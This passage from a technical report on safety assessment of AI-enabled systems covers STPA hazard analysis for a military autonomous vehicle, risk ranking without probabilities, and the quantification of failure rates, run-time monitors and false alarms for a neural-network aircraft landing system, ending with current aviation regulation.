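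| Detector error | Process model | The detector places the soldier 20 metres away instead of 15 | Criticality index, although tests can measure the error | Compare the distance with radar |

In all four cases, the vehicle hits the soldier at about 5.5 m/s (12 mph). The standard would rate the causes in different ways, but they use up the same margin, so engineers can combine them:

distance lost = speed × (extra brake delay + message delay + waiting time) + distance error.

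The total extra distance must stay below 2 metres. If the brakes respond 0.15 seconds late, the vehicle travels 1.5 metres further and still stops in time. A message delay of 0.15 seconds is also harmless by itself. Together, the two delays add 3 metres, and the vehicle hits the soldier at about 3 m/s (7 mph). Engineers using an FMEA to examine one failure at a time could judge both acceptable.

The formula also makes the detector's requirement clearer. If the brakes, messages and waiting rule together use 1.2 metres of the margin, the detector may overestimate the soldier's distance by at most 0.8 metres. Testers can use this limit to decide which errors matter, although the specification is still incomplete because it doesn't define a person. The limit also depends on the condition of the brakes. When the actuator wears, the vehicle must either slow down or start braking earlier.

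Measures can create new hazards, so analysts have to repeat the third step after choosing them. Gentle braking at the first detection would help protect a soldier but might also slow the vehicle unnecessarily more often, and a following truck could hit it. The analysts can record this hazard under "given wrongly", which is already on the list.

### Joining STPA to the military process

In *Adapted Risk Assessment for Safety Certification of AI-Enabled Mission Software Applications*, a 2024 presentation from the US Army's aviation and missile safety office, Mutuel fits STPA into the standard's eight-part process. The losses, hazards and unsafe commands that STPA identifies feed into hazard identification and risk assessment, and the loss scenarios lead to requirements and test cases. STPA supplements the existing process, which still determines who accepts the risk.

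Mutuel's main argument is that the Army has assessed equipment and its use separately. A safety office certifies the design, while commanders deal with the risks of using it. AI makes the two harder to separate because a machine's performance then depends on where and how soldiers use it. STPA puts designers, operators, maintenance staff and people at risk in the same analysis. In Mutuel's example of a helicopter programme, the people with something to lose include pilots, ground troops and noncombatants.

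Mutuel reports that using the method on the Army's future aircraft revealed missing interfaces and produced test cases that involved several disciplines. The slides don't show how many interfaces were missing, how serious the omissions were or whether existing methods would have found them. Mutuel also stresses that the results depend on the team, whose key members need training and experience, and calls such analyses an avenue "but not a complete solution".

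The presentation lists AI among the planned topics for 882F. Meanwhile, the Army office had begun updating its own software safety regulation for AI, including how it determines control authority and levels of rigour. Individual services may therefore set their own AI rules before the Department-wide standard does, which risks each service grading the same detector differently.

### Ranking risks without probabilities

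An STPA of the supply vehicle could easily produce dozens of loss scenarios. It doesn't indicate which to deal with first, and the official who accepts the risk still wants a level such as Serious or Medium. Gregorian and Yoo propose assigning that level with a modified version of the military's risk matrix, which keeps the severity axis but replaces probability with mitigation effectiveness, or how well the planned measures protect against the scenario.

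Gregorian and Yoo's levels follow the standard's own ranking of measures, which treats reducing a risk through the system's design as more effective than detecting and responding to a problem, and both as more effective than training and procedures. Analysts can apply the levels to individual scenarios or to groups of hazards. Gregorian and Yoo demonstrate both on a hypothetical military helicopter.

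They defend the substitution on the grounds that programmes' probability estimates can be entirely subjective, as they found in interviews with risk managers. New components often have no reliability data, so managers have to make up a number. That criticism is fair for the supply vehicle's waiting rule. Nobody could say whether a fatal delay caused by the rule is Remote or Improbable, but it is easy to see whether the only protection is an operator watching a screen.

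MIL-STD-882E requires analysts to rate the accidents that each hazard could cause and to consider software, people and the environment, so it goes too far to say that a matrix based on failures measures only reliability and not safety. The problem lies more in how some programmes use the matrix than in what the standard requires.

The proxy's main weakness is that it covers only half of the calculation:

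accidents per year = times the scenario arises per year × share that the measures fail to stop.

Take two scenarios that could both kill someone. The numbers are again invented:

| Scenario | Times a year | Protection | Share not stopped | Accidents a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soldier steps out from behind a truck | 100 | Automatic radar brake | 1% | 1 |
| Mechanic works under the vehicle while it is switched on | 0.1 | Training | 50% | 0.05 |

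The soldier's scenario causes 20 times as many accidents as the mechanic's, but ranking by mitigation effectiveness alone would put the mechanic's first, because training is the weakest kind of protection. A commander who relied on that ranking and had money for only one improvement would choose the wrong one.

Another limit is that the levels give only a rank order. A radar brake ranks above training, but the ranking doesn't show whether it is twice or 50 times as effective. It also doesn't show whether two measures would fail together, as when mud covers both the radar and the camera. So analysts can't multiply the levels, add up the risks of several scenarios or compare the total with a limit such as BMW's injury budget.

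The proxy is still useful for some decisions. Analysts can use it to compare different protections against the same scenario, because the first factor in the formula is then the same for each. They can use it to identify scenarios that could kill someone and rely on training alone for protection, which programmes should already avoid under the standard. It also works early in design, when changes are cheap and there are no test data.

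A matrix that looks like the standard one could mislead people, though. An official who sees a scenario in the box normally labelled "Improbable" may assume it will happen less than once in a million vehicle lifetimes, when the analyst only meant that the design includes strong protection. Different labels on the axis would prevent that mistake.

When analysts can measure part of the probability, they should use the measurement. The supply vehicle's computers could record how often people step out in front of it, and analysts can estimate the detector's miss rate from tests. They would then need the proxy only for causes such as the waiting rule or a missing requirement.

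### Whether STPA finds more

Gregorian and Yoo claim that STPA identifies hazards better than traditional methods, but their thesis compares the two versions of their own matrix rather than separate teams using STPA and an older method. Leveson supervised the thesis, which is another reason to want independent evidence. Mutuel's helicopter example has no comparison group either.

Hawkins's counts for a lane-centring system don't show whether STPA finds more problems than the guideword method. The STPA count was much higher, but it counted causes, while the guideword count was of malfunctions. One malfunction can have many causes, so the STPA count would probably be higher even if both methods had found the same problems.

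A fair test would give equally experienced teams the same vehicle and the same number of hours, with one group using STPA and the other using FMEA and fault trees. The organisers could plant known problems of each kind, such as a slow actuator, a message queue, a waiting rule and a biased distance estimate, and count how many each team found. They should also plant pairs of problems that are dangerous only in combination, because STPA ought to have its greatest advantage in finding those.

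## Aircraft landing networks and conventional monitors

Civil aviation regulators limit how often an aircraft's systems may fail per flight hour, with stricter limits for more dangerous failures. If a neural network helps to land an aircraft, the manufacturer therefore has to estimate how often the network's mistakes would cause an accident. Ranking hazards by how well the design protects against them, as Gregorian and Yoo propose for military programmes, isn't enough.

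The Swiss company Daedalean studied this problem for a system it built to find runways in camera images, working first with EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, and then with the FAA. *Neural Network Based Runway Landing Guidance for General Aviation Autoland* (Balduzzi, Ferrari Bravo and colleagues, 2021) describes the system, its safety assessment and its flight tests. Daedalean wrote that report itself, although FAA staff observed the flights.

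### From a camera image to a position

The system guides small aircraft towards paved runways in daylight, from 2 nautical miles before the runway to 0.3 (3.7 km to about 560 metres). Its only external sensor is a forward-facing camera. It works in four steps:

1. A neural network finds the runway in the image, and conventional software tracks it from one image to the next.
2. A second network measures six features of the runway's outline, such as the point where its edges would meet in the distance.
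3. Conventional code uses these features and the runway's width, which it looks up in a database, to calculate the aircraft's position.
4. A Kalman filter smooths the result by combining it with a model of how aircraft move.

A mistake in the database makes the calculated position wrong even when the networks measure the outline correctly. If a runway is 25 metres wide but the database lists 30, the calculated distance and height will both be 20% too large.

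### What a wrong position could cause

The severity of a failure depends on whether a pilot is watching and whether anything detects the failure. Balduzzi and colleagues give these ratings:

| Guidance | Pilot watching | No pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Lost, and detected | Minor | Minor |
| Lost, but not detected | Minor | Hazardous |
| Wrong, but detected | Minor | Minor |
| Wrong, and not detected | Major | Catastrophic |

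For large aircraft, the FAA's guidance allows a Major failure about once in 100,000 flight hours, a Hazardous one once in 10 million and a Catastrophic one once in a billion. Minor failures may happen more often. The limits for small aircraft are looser, so the figures for large aircraft are a demanding benchmark here.

In the pilotless version, detecting a wrong position lowers its severity rating from Catastrophic to Minor, because the aircraft can still climb away and try again. This raises the permitted failure rate at least 10,000-fold.

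The limit of one in a billion covers every cause of undetected wrong guidance, so designers must divide it among the camera, the computers, the database and the networks. Balduzzi and colleagues assign each function a level of development rigour, as the military standard does for software, but they do not assign it a numerical share of the limit. In the example below, the designers allow half the limit, or 5 × 10⁻¹⁰ per flight hour, for network errors.

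### Errors that last for seconds

The system processes six images a second. As with the delivery robot's camera, the errors in successive images are related, so the filter can't average them out as well as it could unrelated errors.

To measure this, Balduzzi and colleagues calculated how strongly the error in one image correlates with the errors in later ones:

correlation time = (1 + 2 × sum of the correlations with all later images) / images per second.

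For unrelated errors, the sum is zero and the correlation time is a sixth of a second, the gap between two images. The measured average was about three seconds, or 18 images, for approaches in the training set. Correlation times could be longer at unfamiliar airports. On one approach outside the training set, at Buochs in Switzerland, the errors in one angle had a correlation time of six seconds.

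The effect on a safety calculation can be enormous. In one of their examples, the first network misses the runway in 10% of images, and the tracking software gives up after ten misses in a row. Five minutes of flight contain 1,800 images. If the misses are independent, the chance of losing the runway at least once is about

1,800 × 0.9 × 0.1¹⁰ = 0.00000016,

or one in six million. The 0.9 is the chance that the image before the ten misses was correct.

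If the misses come in runs of 18 images, the network still misses 180 of the 1,800 images, but the misses form ten runs. Each run is long enough for the software to lose the runway, so this happens about ten times in five minutes. The run length comes from the position errors, because Balduzzi and colleagues did not measure it for misses. They state that they assumed independence for simplicity and that a complete assessment would include the correlations.

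Waiting for 20 misses instead of 10 would prevent these losses, but the software would then have to extrapolate the aircraft's position for up to three seconds without a new measurement.

### From errors per image to failures per flight hour

Counting every wrong image as a separate failure would exaggerate the number of failures, because one run of 18 wrong images is a single event. A better formula is

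dangerous runs per approach = images per approach × share of images with a dangerous error / images per run.

At 68 knots, the aircraft takes 90 seconds to fly through the system's operating range, and the camera takes 540 images. If one image in a million has a dangerous error and each run lasts 18 images, the result is

540 × 0.000001 / 18 = 0.00003,

or one dangerous run in about 33,000 approaches. With one landing per one-hour flight, that is also the rate per flight hour, and it is 60,000 times the share allowed for network errors. On four-hour flights the hourly rate would be a quarter as high, although each landing would be just as dangerous.

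Treating the correlation time as the length of a run is a simplification, and the one-in-a-million figure is invented. The true figure would be hard to measure. The position errors in the study roughly follow a normal distribution, under which an error of more than five standard deviations occurs about once in 1.7 million images. But the distribution fits worst for the most extreme errors, which are the ones that could cause a crash.

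A large test set would help less than its size suggests. Balduzzi and colleagues calculate how precisely a million test images would measure the average errors. Collecting the images would take 46 hours of flying, and labelling them would take 20 people about six weeks. If errors persist for three seconds, the images contain only about as much information as 55,000 independent ones, so the margin of error is about four times as wide as it would be if they were all independent.

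They also left one runway out of this calculation because the network's errors there were consistently biased, probably for lack of training data. They explain that the bias would have shifted the calculated glide slope up or down. A filter can't average out such a bias, because it affects every image of the approach, and probably every later approach to the same runway. Testing on more images of familiar runways would not reveal it, so for this kind of error the number of different runways in the test matters more than the number of images.

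### Adding a monitor

If the network's output looks wrong, a run-time monitor could hand over to a simpler controller, such as a conventional autopilot that levels the wings and climbs away.

The monitor can compare the network's position estimate with GPS or an altimeter. It can also check the estimate against physical limits. At 68 knots, the aircraft moves about 6 metres between images, so a jump of 60 metres must be an error. This second check catches sudden errors but not a slow drift or an offset present from the start of the approach.

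A network error is dangerous only if the monitor misses it:

dangerous rate = network error rate × chance that the monitor misses an error, given that one has occurred.

If the monitor misses one error in 1,000, the example rate falls from 3 × 10⁻⁵ to 3 × 10⁻⁸ per flight hour, which is still 60 times the allowed share. A second, unrelated check that misses one in 100 of the remaining errors would reduce the rate to 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is within the allowed share.

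The monitor can also be broken. Suppose its hardware fails once in 100,000 hours and mechanics test it every 100 hours. It will then be broken for one flight in 2,000 on average, which raises the overall chance of missing an error from 0.001 to 0.0015. A test before every one-hour flight would make this increase negligible.

### When both rely on the same camera

A monitor could instead use conventional code to look for the runway's edges in the same image. That would protect against some errors peculiar to the network, but not against a bad image.

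Suppose one in ten of the network's dangerous errors comes from something like low sun or dirt on the lens, and half of these also deceive the monitor. It still misses only one in 1,000 of the others. Its overall miss rate is

0.9 × 0.001 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.051,

or about one in 20. The dangerous rate is 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ per flight hour, about 50 times as high as with an unrelated sensor.

Engineers could easily overlook this. If they tested the monitor by adding false positions to good images, they would find that it missed one in 1,000, but they need to know how it performs on images that have misled the network. Normal flight would produce too few of these images. Showing with 95% confidence that the monitor misses no more than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 network errors, or 100 million approaches at the example's rate. The engineers would have to provoke the errors with simulated glare, dirty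 lenses and unfamiliar runways.

A monitor that relied on GPS wouldn't depend on the camera, but it would stop working when GPS fails or is jammed. One of the project's goals was to find out whether the landing system could serve as a backup in those conditions. An altimeter would still work, but it can't show whether the aircraft is too far to one side.

### False alarms

Daedalean designed a monitor that checks whether an image resembles the training data. Balduzzi and colleagues report a "recall" of 96.4% and a "precision" of 98.6% at the chosen threshold. Recall rises in their results as the threshold becomes more lenient, so it must be the share of good images that the monitor accepts. The monitor thus rejects 3.6% of good images, or about 19 of the 540 on an approach. If a single rejection made the aircraft climb away, it would almost never land.

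Precision is the share of accepted images that are suitable. It can't be used as the monitor's miss rate, because it depends on how many unsuitable images the team put in the test. With a more lenient threshold, the monitor accepted 99.1% of suitable images, but precision fell to 87.6%.

The good images that the monitor rejected showed runways that were very distant, very close or hard to see. Some false alarms would therefore come late in the approach, when the aircraft is low.

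Climbing away has risks of its own, so false alarms belong in the calculation:

accidents per approach = e × m + (e + f) × s,

where e is the network's error rate, m the monitor's miss rate, f the false alarm rate and s the chance that a switch to the simpler controller ends in an accident. The formula cautiously assumes that every missed error causes an accident. Suppose there is one false alarm in 200 approaches, and one switch in 100,000 ends in an accident. With the original monitor and the same network, the total is

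0.00003 × 0.001 + 0.00503 × 0.00001 = 0.00000008.

Without the monitor, the risk would be 0.00003, so the monitor is well worth having. But more than half of the remaining risk comes from false alarms. A more sensitive monitor that missed half as many errors but gave four times as many false alarms would nearly triple the total risk.

### Hazards of the switch

The simpler controller must also have enough room to recover. At the end of the system's operating range, an aircraft on a normal 3° approach is about 30 metres above the ground. If a wrong position makes it descend at 5 metres a second, the height it loses is at least

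rate of descent × (time to detect the error + time to respond).

A monitor that waits for ten suspicious images takes 1.7 seconds to raise an alarm. If the autopilot and engine need another three seconds to stop the descent, the aircraft loses about 23 metres and clears the ground by about 7 metres. With two more seconds of delay, it would crash. Waiting for several images reduces false alarms but uses up time the aircraft needs to recover, much as Uber's one-second pause used up time at Tempe.

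In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) analyse a hypothetical system that steers an aircraft along the runway's centre line after touchdown. They rate both wrong steering and lost steering as Catastrophic, so withholding output may not be safe. Each network has a filter that blocks unfamiliar images. This can prevent wrong steering, but the network then gives no output, which could lead to lost steering.

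Their design therefore has three cameras, each with its own network, and resembles BMW's vote among three sensors. The flight computer must announce a failure if all three results disagree for ten cycles in a row. Two networks that make the same mistake would not trigger this rule, and that could well happen if all three use the same trained model. For example, the model in the study had a mean squared error four to six times as high at night as in the daytime conditions, and darkness affects every camera. Announcing a failure is also not enough when there is no pilot, because the aircraft still needs something to steer it.

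### What the flight tests showed

Daedalean tested its landing system in Florida in March 2021, on a modified Cessna 182. The two flights included 18 approaches, some to runways that were not in the networks' training data. On the first approach, the guidance began 1.9 nautical miles from the runway and stayed within 0.3° of the GPS path for most of the descent. At the start of the approach, 0.3° is roughly 20 to 30 metres.

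The guidance dropped out temporarily on two approaches in the first flight and was slightly wrong in the second flight because of incorrect data in the runway database. Neither problem triggered a warning, because Daedalean had not yet built the function that should have given one. The monitor for unfamiliar images was unfinished and switched off, so the flights provide evidence about the networks but not about that monitor.

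The system also mistook other objects for runways. Balduzzi and colleagues attribute this mostly to a lack of data and to a setting that favoured finding every runway. They distinguish these mistakes from random false detections that happen to line up over several images. These errors were persistent, because a road that looks like a runway in one image will probably look like one in the next.

Eighteen approaches are far too few to estimate a rate of one in 33,000. Even if none had failed, the true failure rate could have been as high as 15%, at 95% confidence.

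The team also simulated approaches by adding random errors to the six runway features. The Kalman filter removed the large jumps in position. However, the simulation drew each image's errors independently, which makes any filter look more effective than it would be against errors that last three seconds.

### The rules for learned components

The first project with EASA produced a development process for neural networks, which Daedalean followed for the landing system. The process adds checks of the training data and the training itself to the usual steps. Engineers must retest the network on the aircraft's computer, because converting it for different hardware can change its results. A later appendix to EASA's *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (2024) examines whether graphics processors, which often run such networks, can meet the existing rules for aircraft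 hardware, and identifies several challenges.

EASA has since begun to turn this work into regulation. In November 2025 it proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, in response to the EU's AI Act. It planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply the framework to particular areas of aviation, according to *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation* (Bailey, 2025). In June 2026 it also published a proposed third version of its guidance.

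In a paper for a September 2026 conference of aviation authorities, EASA (2026) distinguishes AI that assists people, AI that acts under human oversight, and advanced automation with little or no human intervention. The landing system with a pilot belongs to the first group. EASA wants the evidence for a learned component to be clearly linked to the aircraft's safety assessment, and it expects performance monitoring after deployment. It also warns that putting a human "in the loop" is not enough. It does not set a numerical error rate for a network.

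The industry's own standard is also taking time. A joint committee of SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, its European counterpart for aviation electronics, has worked on AI since 2019. Its standard, ARP6983 / ED-324, covers the development of aircraft and ground systems that use machine learning. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025) set a publication target of June 2026. EUROCAE's *Annual Report 2025* (2026), published in June 2026, still listed the standard as under development, though it may describe the position at the end of 2025. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page sets a mid-2027 target for supporting information and for a study of what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error.

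A finished process standard would specify what evidence to collect, but developers would still need a number for the fault tree. In July 2026, Paul and colleagues listed two open questions: how to quantify a network's failure probability as engineers do for a conventional sensor, and how to detect its failures reliably during operation. Developers need both answers to use the monitor formula, because each supplies one of its factors.
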